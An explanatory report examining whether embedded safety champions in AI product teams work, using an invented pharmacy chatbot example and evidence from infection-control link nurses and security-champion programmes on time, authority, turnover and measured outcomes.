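# Embedded safety champions in AI product teams: do they work?

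## What a safety champion is and how the role is meant to work

A safety champion is a member of a product team who promotes and supports safety practice in that team, usually alongside another job. A product team is the engineers, designers and managers who build and release one product or feature. A central safety team of full-time specialists sets the safety rules and trains and supports the champions. The arrangement is older than products built on artificial intelligence (AI). Since the 1980s, hospitals have had link nurses, who work on a ward, connect it with the hospital's infection-control team and promote that team's guidelines. Software firms have security champions, who are developers or other team members that act as the contact for software security. AI companies tend to use the term "responsible AI champions". "Responsible AI" is the industry's name for work on fairness, privacy,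 safety and related concerns.

The clearest job description comes from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security. It recommends one champion in every development team, who may be a developer, a tester or a product manager. The champion gets extra training and a set number of hours a week for security work. The champion helps to check and rank security defects, takes part in every risk assessment and design review, and keeps the team informed about open problems. The Royal College of Nursing's *The role of the link nurse in infection prevention and control (IPC)* (2021) lists similar duties for link nurses, who set an example, teach colleagues, carry information between ward and specialists, and challenge poor practice.

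A person's title is a poor guide to whether they do this work. *Training and education provided to local change champions within implementation trials*, a review of health-care research, lists ten labels for people in such go-between roles, from "knowledge broker" to "boundary spanner". In AI, *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses "champion" both for people with a formal, trained role and for employees who push for responsible AI because they care about it. Enthusiasts whom nobody appointed have no time set aside for the work and no formal right to their colleagues' attention, while appointees may have both but little enthusiasm.

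### Four roles that look similar

A safety champion knows the product better than a full-time safety specialist does but knows less about hazards, and has to fit safety work around another job. Champions often lack the formal authority of a manager who approves releases, meaning a written right to require a change, delay a release or take the matter to someone who can. They also lack an outside auditor's independence, because they work every day beside the people whose decisions are in question and often have the same deadline.

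A safety champion is most easily confused with an "AI champion", who promotes the use of AI tools at work. OpenAI's *The AI Champion role* (2025) describes people who help colleagues move from trying AI out to using it routinely. Signs of success include time saved and improved quality. The description includes responsible use, but the aim is adoption. GitLab, which makes software-development tools, has similar champions. According to its *Hub & Spoke & Hub*, they spend 5 to 10% of their time, or two to four hours of a 40-hour week, finding uses for AI and coaching teammates. A central AI group handles security, data and governance review. One person could hold both roles, but the combination would be awkward because a safety champion may do the most good when a feature does not ship.

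### Why organisations choose the model

Black Duck's *BSIMM14* (2023), a survey of software-security programmes, counted about 3,600 central specialists in 130 firms with some 270,000 developers, or one specialist for every 75 developers. The same firms had about 7,500 security champions. If each champion spent a tenth of the week on security, together they would supply the hours of 750 full-time specialists, adding about a fifth to the existing specialists' hours. The case for champions therefore has to rest on something besides the hours they add.

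The role is meant to work mostly through closeness to the team. Someone inside the team hears about a design while it is still easy to change, and colleagues may take advice from that person which they would resent from head office. *Challenges and solutions when adopting DevSecOps* (2021), a review of research on building security into fast software development, reports that programmers are less likely to see a champion from their own team as an outsider holding up progress. Morena, Gaias and Larkin (2022) make a similar case for hospitals in *Understanding the Role of Clinical Champions*. They argue that effective champions are typically informal leaders, people without rank whom colleagues respect and consult, and that clinicians may be more willing to adopt a practice when a respected colleague approves of it than when a supervisor does. They propose this as a theory and do not test it.

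Organisations often call the resulting structure "hub and spoke". A central team (the hub) sets rules, and people in each division (the spokes) carry them out. Microsoft, for example, based its responsible AI programme on the structure it already used for privacy, security and accessibility. The hub also provides training and tools, and the spokes send it questions and problems. What happens to those depends on what the hub has the power to do.

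### From appointment to less harm

A champion prevents harm mainly by influencing other people's decisions, so several things have to happen in order. The organisation has to select a suitable person, train them and free some of their working time. The champion then has to notice a problem and either persuade the team to act or escalate the problem to someone more senior. Finally, someone has to change the decision about the product, and that change has to reduce the harm.

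In an invented example, a pharmacy chain is six weeks from launching a chat assistant in its app that answers questions about medicines. When parents ask about a painkiller for a child, the assistant sometimes gives the adult dose. Ana, a tester, spends half a day a week as the team's safety champion.

A manager can choose the wrong champion. Suppose Ana's manager chose her because she was new and had room in her calendar, but nobody on the team asks her advice yet. Morena and colleagues instead recommend watching whom people already turn to for guidance and picking that person. The choice probably matters a good deal. *Champions in context* compared 11 American maternity hospitals that were introducing contraceptive care after childbirth. Drawing on 78 interviews, it found that champions strongly influenced how the effort turned out.

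Training may then not fit the product. Ana takes a one-hour course on fairness and privacy, but nobody shows her how to test medical answers. Or she learns how but has no time to do it, because the payment page is late and she spends her half-day on that. This is role overload, in which the champion has more duties than the allotted time allows and the main job takes priority over the added role. The Royal College of Nursing describes link nurses who struggled to attend training events because of clinical pressures and staff shortages. AWS's *Build a Security Champions Program*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, warns that without executive support, development teams will not commit their time consistently.

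Ana could overlook the fault even with the time and the training. If the designers give her the test questions and all of them are about adults, the assistant will pass.

If she does find it, the product manager may answer that the app carries a disclaimer and that the date is fixed. Nahar and colleagues saw how persuasion can fail when they observed meetings and interviewed staff at one technology organisation in 2023. A committed governance group had produced templates, workflows and training, which data scientists largely ignored. One data scientist skipped the fairness section of a design template, and one team filled in its assessment forms afterwards to show clients that it had complied. The researchers caution against generalising from a single organisation. They also found that persuasion can be improved. In their experiment with 29 practitioners, those who read vivid, surprising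 stories about harms from their own kind of system spent about ten times as long looking for harms as those who read ordinary stories. This result does not show whether any product changed.

When persuasion fails, Ana needs a way to escalate the problem. Under the AWS guidance, the champion reports a problem with enough information for someone to decide whether to accept the risk, reduce it or stop the release. If Ana can only go back to the product manager, the matter ends there. Even if she can take it to a central safety team and the specialists agree with her, the assistant may still launch on schedule if that team can only advise. A release gate, which is a check that a product must pass before release, would help only if it covered medical answers.

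A team can change a decision and still not fix the problem. Suppose the team adds a filter that sends any question containing the word "child" to a pharmacist. Parents who write "my son" or "a six-year-old" still get the adult dose. Researchers who study organisations call this decoupling, which means that practice departs from the stated policy or doesn't produce the intended results. *Infection control link nurses in acute care hospitals* (Dekker, Jongerden and colleagues, 2019) lists two hospital link-nurse programmes in which working practices improved but infections did not fall.

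If each of the seven links held 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about 21% of the time (0.8^7 ≈ 0.21). Real links are hardly independent, since an overloaded champion will also notice less. Still, because failures compound across the links, a programme can look healthy at every step and prevent rather little.

Colleagues may also learn from a champion how to avoid mistakes, so that nobody has to win an argument about them later. Fewer reported problems could therefore mean either that colleagues are making fewer mistakes or that the champion has stopped looking.

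### How to read the evidence

Claims about champions rest on several kinds of number. The figures below are invented and continue the pharmacy case.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Activity count | How much of the programme exists | 40 of 50 teams have a champion |
| Process measure | What people do | Teams tested children's doses before 30 of 40 releases |
| Outcome measure | The harm to be prevented | The assistant gives 8 wrong doses per 10,000 answers |
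| Before-and-after study | The same teams, earlier and later | Wrong doses fell from 12 to 8 per 10,000 |
| Controlled study | Teams with champions against teams without, over the same period | From 12 to 8 with champions, from 12 to 10 without |
| Risk ratio | The risk in one group divided by the risk in the other | 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8, a risk one-fifth lower |
| Confidence interval | The range of uncertainty around an estimate | 0.8 (0.6 to 1.1): from 40% lower to 10% higher |

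Activity counts are common because they are easy to collect. OWASP grades a company partly on whether some, half or most of its teams have a champion. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers who work with generative AI, reported that 42.6% of survey respondents had taken training in ethics or responsible AI. Neither measure can show whether products turned out differently. Much of the health-care research has a related weakness. *The effectiveness of champions in implementing innovations in health care* (Santos, Graham and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 35 quantitative studies, about seven in ten of which recorded only whether a champion was present, not what the champion did. Five of the seven studies that looked at uptake by whole organisations linked champions to more use of new practices. The evidence on patients' health was mixed or limited.

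Such a link doesn't prove that champions caused anything. In the Black Duck survey, firms with security champions also carried out more security activities of other kinds. Older programmes tend to have more of both, and Black Duck concedes that it cannot tell cause from effect.

A before-and-after study follows the same people through a change, so readers find its result easy to believe, even though other things change at the same time. In a Hong Kong trial that Dekker and colleagues summarise, incorrect catheter care fell from 63% to 36% on wards where link nurses taught their colleagues, but it also fell from 68% to 48% on the comparison wards. Subtracting that 20-point drop from the 27-point drop on the taught wards leaves a difference of 7 percentage points. The trial assigned wards to the teaching at random, which is the best protection against comparing unlike groups, but that protection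 was weak with only three comparison wards.

A confidence interval accounts only for chance. Researchers usually report a 95% interval, computed by a method that would capture the true value in 95 of 100 repeated studies. If the interval around a risk ratio includes 1, the data are compatible with no effect. Results can also depend heavily on how the outcome is defined. After one American hospital trained link nurses to prevent urinary infections from catheters, the rate ratio (a risk ratio for events over time) was 0.67 under a new definition of such infections, with an interval of 0.48 to 0.93. That is a fall of about one-third. Under the old definition, the ratio was 1.12, with an interval of 0.88 to 1.43, which indicates no clear change. Because this was a before-and-after study, even the fall might have had another cause.

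### Workload, authority, turnover and results

Four questions can identify most of the places where the champion role breaks down. The two about workload are how many hours the champion actually gets and what is dropped when a deadline comes. The two about authority are whether the champion can require a change or a delay, or at least reach someone who can, and whether that right is in writing.

Turnover gets less attention than it should. Each time a champion leaves, the team has to select and train a replacement, who must then earn the colleagues' trust that the champion model depends on. OWASP's *Security Champions Guide* warns that champions can become disillusioned and even burn out if no programme actively supports them.

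Measured results are the kind of evidence AI companies have least of. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) covers 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. Interviews were the main method in 106 of them, and two ran controlled experiments. The longest record of what a role like this can change comes from hospitals, which have used link nurses for about four decades and have their own reasons to count infections.

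## Infection-control link nurses: effects on hygiene and infections

Between 7 and 10% of hospital patients worldwide get an infection while being treated for something else, according to *Effectiveness of Infection Control Teams in Reducing Healthcare-Associated Infections* (Thandar, Rahman and colleagues, 2022). Up to 70% of these infections are preventable. Prevention depends a good deal on routine acts, such as cleaning hands between patients and handling a catheter correctly. Staff often skip these acts, and the link nurse's job is to get colleagues to do them more often.

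Link nurses teach and encourage colleagues and turn hospital policy into practical instructions for their own ward, according to *Development of blueprint materials* (Dekker, Vis and colleagues, 2026). Some also audit the ward's practice, count infections and watch for early signs of an outbreak. The role can take little time. Thandar and colleagues report that link nurses in Donati and colleagues' trial (2020) in an Italian hospital had three hours of training. The nurses then recorded how their colleagues worked and met with the head nurse and an infection-control nurse for 30 minutes every three months to review the results.

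### Studies in the 2019 review

Dekker and colleagues' 2019 review found 29 publications on link nurses from 1980 to 2018. Twelve described a programme, seven compared a hospital before and after introducing one, and only one was a randomised trial. Some of the evaluations gave little evidence. For example, a 2009 report on Scotland's Cleanliness Champions programme said it had a substantial positive influence on infection control, but gave no measurements of staff practice or infection rates.

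In the oldest study, Ross (1981) reported on liaison nurses at a 650-bed American hospital. Infection rates fell on nine of 11 wards. If each ward's rate had been equally likely to rise or fall, nine or more would have fallen only about 3% of the time (67 of 2,048 possible combinations), so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the wards were all in one hospital, and a new disinfectant or a change in how staff counted infections could have lowered rates on many wards at once. Ross also had no figures from before the nurses started, so the fall seems to have come between the programme's first and second years.

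Millward and colleagues (1993) compared wards across three British health districts, one of which had link nurses. They audited 20 wards on eight infection-control topics. Wards with link nurses scored higher, with a p-value of 0.0006. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. Link nurses also scored 69% on a knowledge test, compared with 52% for other nurses.

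Neither result shows that the programme caused the difference. Only one district had link nurses, so the audit cannot separate their effect from other advantages the district may have had, such as a stronger infection-control team. Nurses who take on the role may also have known more to begin with. Dekker and colleagues also considered the samples too small for the analysis.

Miyachi and colleagues (2007) followed infections for longer. At a Japanese university hospital with 1,133 beds, the monthly rate of MRSA, a bacterium that resists many common antibiotics, fell from 6.3% to 5.0% after link nurses started, and the fall held over two years of follow-up. The use of hand soap rose by 17.3%. However, the hospital was introducing its preventive measures in steps, so link nurses were not the only change. Miyachi and colleagues also mention regression to the mean. Hospitals tend to start programmes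 when infection rates are unusually high, and those rates usually fall afterwards even without a programme.

The largest reported improvements in hand hygiene come from two studies without control groups. At an 850-bed private hospital in China, Seto and colleagues (2013) involved link nurses in brainstorming sessions, a poster competition and monitoring colleagues. Compliance rose from 50% to 83%. Sopirala and colleagues (2014) reported a rise from 30% to 93% at a 1,191-bed American medical centre.

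Both hospitals also tracked how much soap or hand rub they used, which provides a check on the compliance figures. In the Chinese hospital, compliance rose by two-thirds, but hand rub use rose by only 12%, from 8.1 to 9.1 litres per 1,000 patient-days. In the American one, compliance tripled while soap use rose by 63%. Part of the gap may arise because staff can switch between soap and rub, and because doctors and visitors use them too. But people also clean their hands more often when they know someone is watching, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect, so consumption is probably a more reliable measure of how much changed.

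Sopirala and colleagues also counted infections. In the year with link nurses, MRSA rates were 28% lower than in the two years before, and the rate of MRSA in the bloodstream was 41% lower. Tsuchida and colleagues (2007) found a larger fall at a 560-bed Japanese hospital. Four link nurses first helped to identify problems in the care of central lines (catheters in large veins). Link nurses then taught colleagues and observed their work. Over the next two years, bloodstream infections from these lines fell from 4.0 to 1.1 per 1,000 catheter-days. The programme was unusually specific, targeting one procedure and one kind of infection. Again, there was no comparison group.

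Dekker and colleagues warn that publication bias may have affected the published evidence, because hospitals have more reason to report their results when infections fall. Wilbrandt and colleagues (2001), however, reported no fall in infections when they compared four German hospitals that introduced link nurses with four that did not, although contact between the wards and the infection-control staff increased. Their paper's title refers to a "low initial infection rate", so there may have been little room for improvement.

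There is even less evidence on cost. Lloyd-Smith and colleagues (2014) worked with three Canadian hospitals and put the cost of a link-nurse programme at $490 per bed, against $596 for an additional infection-control specialist. Link nurses were therefore 18% cheaper, but nobody established how many infections either option would prevent, so it is unclear which is better value. Link nurses would have to prevent at least 82% as many infections as the specialist to cost less per infection avoided. Dekker and colleagues add that the comparison left out important costs and consequences.

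### An Iranian study in which hand hygiene improved but other precautions did not

Ghorbanmovahhed, Shahbazi and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of implementing of an infection control link nurse program*, divided 16 wards of a teaching hospital in north-west Iran into two matched groups. They randomly chose one group to get two link nurses per ward and used the other for comparison. Seventy-seven nurses took part in each group. An observer recorded 6,868 moments that called for a nurse to clean their hands, about half before the programme and half six months after it.

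On the wards with link nurses, nurses cleaned their hands at 18.8% of these moments before the programme and 37.3% afterwards. On the other wards, the figure changed little, from 16.5% to 16.2%. Nurses on the wards with link nurses also became less likely to wear gloves instead of cleaning their hands.

Link nurses had no clear effect on compliance with standard precautions, the rules on hand hygiene, protective clothing, needles, waste and spills that apply to every patient. On a 20-point questionnaire, the average score rose from 13.4 to 14.0 on the wards with link nurses and fell from 12.7 to 12.6 on the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

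The two results probably differed mainly because the researchers observed nurses' hand cleaning but relied on nurses' own reports of their precautions. Before the programme, 71% of nurses in the link-nurse group said they always washed their hands between patients, but the observer saw that group clean their hands less than a fifth of the time. Afterwards, 94% said "always", while the observed figure was 37%. A questionnaire can show little improvement when people rate themselves highly at the start. Some other answers also started near the maximum, with about 94% of the link-nurse group already saying they always put used sharps in the proper box.

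The questionnaire also covered many practices that the programme may have barely addressed. Only five of its 20 items concern hand hygiene. Scores improved significantly on the group of questions that includes those five and on the group about sharps, but not on the questions about masks, gowns and other protective equipment. This may be because nurses can decide alone to clean their hands but can wear a gown only if the ward has one available, though Ghorbanmovahhed and colleagues did not test that explanation.

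The results fit a small improvement in standard precautions somewhat better than no improvement. After adjustment for differences between the nurses, the gain was 5.2 percentage points (confidence interval −0.3 to 10.7, p = 0.064). An unadjusted comparison of the final scores gave a p-value of 0.031, which is below the usual 0.05 threshold.

The hand-hygiene result is less certain than its narrow interval (16.4 to 25.3 percentage points) suggests. The observer knew which wards had link nurses and had helped to train them. The analysis also treated each nurse as independent, although nurses on the same ward share habits. The Hawthorne effect alone can hardly explain a doubling on one set of wards and no change on the other, since the same person watched both, but the observer's expectations could explain some of the difference.

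### What the randomised trials show

Thandar and colleagues looked only at randomised trials and found nine. Each trial assigned whole wards, dialysis units or nursing homes to an infection-control team or to a comparison group. The team worked through link nurses or similar staff in five of the nine trials. Thandar and colleagues judged all nine to have a high risk of bias, partly because it is hard to hide from staff that they are in such a programme.

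The main estimate for infections, a risk ratio of 0.65, comes from three trials with 2,511 patients or residents. The paper's abstract gives the confidence interval as 0.45 to 1.07, but its summary table gives 0.40 to 1.07. The table is almost certainly right. A ratio's confidence interval is normally symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so the estimate should equal the square root of the product of its two ends. That is 0.65 if the lower end is 0.40, but 0.69 if it is 0.45.

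Under usual care, 116 of every 1,000 people had an infection, against an estimated 75 with an infection-control team. The interval around that estimate runs from 46 to 124, so the trials are compatible with anything from 70 fewer infections per 1,000 people to 8 more. Thandar and colleagues write in their abstract that the teams "did not reduce" infections, which is too strong. The trials did not demonstrate a reduction, but most of the interval is below the usual-care rate. They rate the certainty of this evidence as very low, the lowest grade on a standard four-step scale.

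The pooled figure is even weaker evidence about link nurses, because two of the three trials had none. In a Thai hospital, an infection-control doctor and nurse visited the wards, identified each patient's risks and worked with the ward staff to reduce them. In American dialysis units, specialists advised on antibiotics and on managing infected catheters. Together these two trials gave a risk ratio of 0.52 (interval 0.30 to 0.88). The third trial, by Baldwin and colleagues (2010), used link nurses in Irish nursing homes. It measured the proportion of residents with MRSA and found a risk ratio of 0.98 (interval 0.67 to 1.41). The apparent benefit in the pooled figure thus comes from specialists who worked without link nurses.

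The compliance figure does concern link nurses. It is a risk ratio of 1.17 (confidence interval 1.00 to 1.38), where a ratio above 1 means better compliance. For every 1,000 observations or nurses, the number following the guideline would rise from 419 to 491, with a plausible range from no change to 160 more. Because the lower end of the interval is exactly "no difference", the result only just counts as significant. Thandar and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as moderate.

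That rating covers a narrow set of circumstances. Both trials behind the figure, from 1990 and 1991, took place in Hong Kong, shared two researchers (Ching and Seto) and concerned urinary catheter care. The average follow-up was five weeks. In the 1990 trial, link nurses demonstrated the technique to groups of six to ten colleagues, while the comparison wards had only lectures. The pooled result is good evidence that a demonstration by a colleague improves one procedure for about a month, but it provides little evidence on whether a link nurse can keep a whole ward's hygiene up for years.

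Thandar and colleagues' descriptions of the five trials with link nurses, or with staff in a similar role, show where the gap lies.

| Trial | Setting | Practice | Infections or MRSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ching 1990 | Hospital, Hong Kong | Fewer errors in catheter care than with lectures alone | Not measured |
| Seto 1991 | Hospital, Hong Kong | Practice scores of 5.0 and 5.6, against 3.3 with lectures alone | Not measured |
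| Baldwin 2010 | Nursing homes, Ireland | Audit score of 82%, against 64% | Risk ratio 0.98 (0.67 to 1.41) |
| McConeghy 2017 | Nursing homes, United States | More hand-washing and cleaner surfaces | 6.7% lower (36.2% lower to 36.4% higher) |
| Donati 2020 | Hospital, Italy | Self-reported precautions 15.4 out of 20, against 14.3 | Not measured |

All five trials reported better practice. None of the three hospital trials counted infections, and the two nursing-home trials that measured infections or MRSA found no clear difference. Both trials' intervals are wide enough to include either a fall or a rise of a quarter. Thandar and colleagues call for a trial directly comparing infection-control teams with and without link nurses, which would isolate what the link nurse adds.

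### Studies since 2024

Recent research has mostly examined link nurses' knowledge and training rather than their effects on hygiene and infections. Ni, Du and colleagues (2025) reviewed 40 studies on these topics in *Current state of training needs and programs for infection control liaison nurses*. One of the better results they cite is a rise in the average infection-control quality score of medical institutions in Shanghai, from 93.0 to 94.5, after a training programme. Such a small change near the top of the scale is weak evidence of any benefit to patients.

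The most striking recent result on infections comes from *Effect of the implementation of infection prevention measures* (Neuwirth, Marche and colleagues, 2024), a study of three orthopaedic and trauma wards where a link physician introduced a package of measures. German rules require hospital departments with a high infection risk to appoint a link physician, who takes a 40-hour course and usually holds a senior position in the department. After the measures were introduced, the share of times staff cleaned their hands before touching a patient rose from 37% to 73%. Infections fell from 58 after 1,430 operations to 34 after 1,583, a risk ratio of 0.53 (confidence interval 0.35 to 0.79).

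A fall of nearly half is large, and the interval excludes "no effect". But the package included screening for resistant bacteria, antiseptic washing, antibiotic nasal ointment and new hand-rub dispensers on the beds, any of which alone could have prevented infections. The study had no control group, and it compared March to August of one year with January to June of the next. More importantly for the question of champions, the link physician was in post before the study began. Neuwirth and colleagues therefore measured the effect of giving an existing champion a well-prepared programme, support from the hospital's hygiene department and regular data to show colleagues, not the effect of appointing one. The physician's seniority may have helped, but they did not compare senior champions with junior ones.

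A trial in Milan should fill part of the gap. Syfrah, a directory of clinical trials, lists the site as the Centro Cardiologico Monzino, a heart hospital. According to TrialX's *infection control link nurses program to improve compliance with standard precautions*, researchers are randomising eight hospital units, four of which will each get a trained link nurse, and will measure infections as well as hygiene. Tundra Space's *Effectiveness of Implementing an Infection Control Link Nurses Program* gives a start date of March 2025, 12 months of follow-up and a planned completion date of August 2026. The listings contain no results. With only four units in each group, the trial could detect a large fall in infections but would probably miss a modest one.

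### Why practice improves more readily than infection rates

Part of the answer is arithmetic. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two equal groups at the usual 0.05 threshold. The number of observations each group needs is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the proportions in the two groups. To detect a change in hand hygiene from 18.8% to 37.3%, as in the Iranian hospital, each group needs only about 90 observations. An observer can collect those in a few days.

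An effect on infections is much harder to detect. Suppose, for illustration, that missed hand-cleaning causes 30% of a hospital's infections, and that those infections fall in proportion to missed occasions. In the Iranian study, the missed share fell from 81.2% to 62.7%, or by 23%, which would reduce total infections by about 7%. At the rate of 116 infections per 1,000 people in Thandar and colleagues' pooled trials, a trial would need about 25,000 patients in each group to detect that fall. The pooled trials had 2,511 people altogether. Assigning whole wards instead of individuals raises both requirements further, because people on one ward tend to resemble each other. Hand hygiene could therefore double and prevent a worthwhile number of infections without any of the existing trials being able to show it.

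The calculation also shows why a large effect would be surprising. Infections depend on the patient's health, the operation, the catheter and the cleaning of the room, and a hand-hygiene champion influences only some of these. Programmes without link nurses show the same pattern. *The effectiveness of interventions to reduce the transmission of acute respiratory infections*, a review of research in care homes, includes a Dutch trial in which hand hygiene rose from 12% to 36%. Pneumonia was 13% lower than in the comparison homes, with an interval from 40% lower to 26% higher. *Multimodal Hand Hygiene Interventions and Clinical Healthcare-Associated Infection Outcomes* (2026), a review of hospital campaigns, reports generally favourable trends in infections but a serious or critical risk of bias throughout the evidence.

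Process measures are also easier to inflate than infection counts are to lower. Link nurses teach the same acts that observers score, and staff can perform those acts just while an observer is present. In *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation* (Livorsi, Goedken and colleagues, 2018), which drew on 108 staff in ten American hospitals, staff regarded directly observed hand-hygiene data as inaccurate. Infection counts have their own problem, as the urinary-infection study with two definitions showed, but a nurse can't lower them by behaving differently only while being observed.

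The studies are too weak to rule out a useful effect, but the better-designed ones do not strengthen the case for one. The large falls in infection that Sopirala, Tsuchida and Miyachi reported all came from hospitals without a comparison group, while Wilbrandt's controlled study and the two nursing-home trials found no clear fall. If link nurses regularly cut infections by a third or more, the controlled studies would probably have shown at least a hint of it. The most reasonable guess seems to be that link nurses reduce infections slightly by improving general hygiene, and perhaps reduce them more where they work with specialists on a single dangerous procedure, as they did with central lines in Japan.

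The weak effects may be partly due to link nurses not doing the job. In a survey included by Dekker and colleagues, 48% of 205 head nurses who held the link role in 20 Egyptian hospitals never performed its duties. In a German university hospital, link nurses rarely provided the services the role was meant to include, and one barrier was that nobody released them from their other work.

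## Link-nurse programmes in Dutch hospitals: time, mandate and turnover

In 2018, Dekker, van Mansfeld and colleagues surveyed 72 of the 74 hospitals in the Netherlands about how they organise link nurses (*Infection control link nurse programs in Dutch acute care hospitals*, 2020). One infection-control practitioner, a specialist who trains and supports link nurses, answered for each hospital. Four of these practitioners also gave interviews.

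Forty-eight hospitals (67%) had a programme and 18 (25%) were planning one. The other six had stopped theirs. Three said the link nurses had too little time and power, two said ward and hospital managers had not supported the programme, and one was busy with a merger.

None of the six gave poor results as the reason, but few hospitals would have known if results were poor. Only about half of the hospitals with a running programme had evaluated it. Most of those had asked whether link nurses and others were satisfied, and just two had looked at infections. In the interviews, practitioners seemed to judge success by gut feeling and by what they saw on ward rounds. One had seen more information leaflets on wards with an active link nurse.

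These answers come from the people who run the programmes. They gave a median score of 7 out of 10 for how far link nurses helped them reach their goals, but Dekker and colleagues warn that members of such a small profession may have answered too favourably. The practitioners' complaints are probably more reliable than their praise, since they had little reason to make their own programmes look weak. However, they may have been readier to blame ward managers than to admit that their own training sessions were dull.

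### Selection, training and duties

Ward managers choose most link nurses. In two-thirds of the programmes managers nominated candidates, and in 60% they designated someone (hospitals could give several answers). About 40% accepted volunteers, and one hospital had an application procedure. Nearly all programmes included nurses, and 30 of 48 included other staff, such as physiotherapists or laboratory technicians, but only one included doctors.

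When asked which qualities a link nurse needs, 33 of 40 practitioners chose "motivated" and 28 chose "proactive". Only four chose "natural leader" and three chose "assertive". Respondents picked about three qualities on average, so the low counts do not mean they considered assertiveness useless. Its low ranking is still odd, because the job involves telling colleagues they are doing something wrong.

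Link nurses get little training. Forty-two of the 48 programmes offered some, usually in sessions of about two hours. Half of the 40 hospitals that gave a number held fewer than four sessions a year, and only six held more than four. A link nurse who attended every session would therefore typically get at most eight hours a year. Three-quarters of the programmes with training used lectures, and half included skills practice. Most hospitals chose topics in response to recent events, and only a fifth followed an annual plan.

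The most common goals for link nurses were to raise awareness, connect the ward with the specialists and answer colleagues' questions. In 40 of the 48 programmes, they were also meant to help put guidelines into practice, and in half they could contribute to the ward's own guidelines. A link nurse can pursue all of these goals only by informing or persuading people. Thirty-four hospitals had a written role profile, and five practitioners did not know whether theirs did. Dekker and colleagues do not report whether any profile gave link nurses formal authority.

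### How programmes change over the years

Programmes often start in response to an outbreak or an upcoming inspection. One practitioner said it took an outbreak of resistant bacteria to convince the hospital's management, and another approached ward managers while the hospital was preparing for an accreditation inspection. The practitioners then worked out the content as they went along. One hospital began with compulsory central meetings but had too little time for teaching during an outbreak. It later dropped the meetings and left each specialist to keep in touch with their own wards. Another hospital did not start training for new link nurses one year because it needed the time to teach nurses a new patient-record system.

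*Evaluation of an infection control link nurse program* (Dekker, Jongerden and colleagues, 2023) gives the best year-by-year record, from a 700-bed university hospital in Amsterdam. All 25 inpatient wards had a link nurse when the programme started in 2014. The number then fell every year, to 20 in 2018. No ward dropped out for longer than a year, so the five wards without a link nurse in 2018 presumably did not include any of the three that lacked one in 2017. If so, at least eight of the 25 wards had a gap at some point. The number of outpatient clinics taking part, out of 18, fluctuated between eight and 14.

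Appointed link nurses often missed meetings. Attendance over the five years averaged 61% for inpatient wards and 34% for outpatient clinics. If the yearly averages cover only wards that were taking part, a typical meeting reached about 68% of all inpatient wards in 2014 and 48% in 2018.

Meanwhile, the specialists expanded the programme. In 2017 they added training in how to change colleagues' habits, and in 2018 they added written annual plans for individual wards. Hand hygiene compliance rose from 45% to 71% between 2014 and 2018, but there were no comparison wards, and the rise came while fewer wards were taking part.

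### Ward duties come first

When a ward is short of staff, the link role is easy to drop. A nurse who skips a patient's medication will hear about it within the hour, but may never hear about a skipped hand-washing audit, because nobody can say which infection it would have prevented. In their 2019 review, Dekker and colleagues found five papers in which low staffing and heavy workloads left link nurses too little time. Two papers described programmes that had closed because of operational difficulties.

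The problem also occurs outside the Netherlands. *Work Experiences Among Infection Control Link Nurses in ICUs* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 12 link nurses from intensive-care units in 12 hospitals in Chongqing, China. One said that nurses have to finish their primary duties before they have any energy for infection control. Another described emergencies in which staff had no time to disinfect a surface for the required 15 seconds, or even to put on protective equipment. Several wanted training, and one asked for scheduled hours and a financial reward or certificate.

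After an outbreak, one Dutch hospital appointed only eight link nurses, released each of them from ward duty for eight hours a week and compensated their departments financially. The released time came to 64 hours a week, more than one and a half full-time jobs. The payment matters as much as the hours, because a manager who can pay for cover has less reason to take the time back. But eight people cannot cover every ward, and a link nurse's main advantage over a specialist is being on the ward. Dekker and colleagues report no results from this hospital, so it is unclear whether a few link nurses with protected time do better than many without it.

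### Correcting colleagues without rank

*Role perception of infection control link nurses* (Dekker, van Mansfeld and colleagues, 2022) is based on interviews with 26 link nurses from Dutch hospitals, 17 individually in 2019 and nine in online groups in 2020. All had volunteered, so nurses who liked the role are probably over-represented. The lead researcher runs the programme at one of the hospitals, although a colleague interviewed the nurses there. The lead researcher also began as a link nurse, according to the trade-magazine article *Searching for the Missing Link (Nurse)* (Diamond, 2020).

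Some link nurses made useful improvements without any authority. One turned several long cleaning protocols into a single plan for the department. Another hung a large mirror so colleagues could check that they had put on their protective equipment properly. These changes made the right behaviour easier and didn't require anyone to admit a mistake.

Link nurses can find it hard to correct a colleague. One nurse did not dare to speak up at first, but gained confidence from feeling that the organisation supported her. It also helped her to think of speaking up as something she did for patients rather than for herself. A link nurse at an outpatient clinic had seen no change two weeks after promoting hand hygiene and did not know what to try next.

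Whether such advice has any effect often depends on the ward manager. One link nurse knew which colleagues broke the rules and talked to them about it. If that failed, she could go to her supervisor, who "has much more authority than I do". Link nurses whose managers did not back them felt this undermined their role. In the Amsterdam hospital, the less active link nurses said their managers failed to make infection prevention a priority. These nurses may partly have been making excuses, but ward managers there also said their own support was pivotal in dealing with resistance.

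A ward manager may have little influence over doctors. Two papers in the 2019 review reported that medical staff did not accept the link nurse's role or the need for infection-control practice. Dekker and colleagues suggest that their programme reached outpatient clinics poorly partly because a link nurse there may be the only nurse in a team of several professions. One nurse in Chongqing organised meetings to analyse infection cases, but so few people took part that she often did the analysis alone.

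Little evidence supports the usual advice to appoint experienced nurses on the grounds that colleagues are more likely to listen to them. Dekker and colleagues asked the Amsterdam link nurses how empowered they felt in the role and found almost no correlation with years of work experience (r = 0.09). But how empowered nurses feel doesn't show whether colleagues listen to them, and several link nurses said in interviews that being a senior nurse helped them take part.

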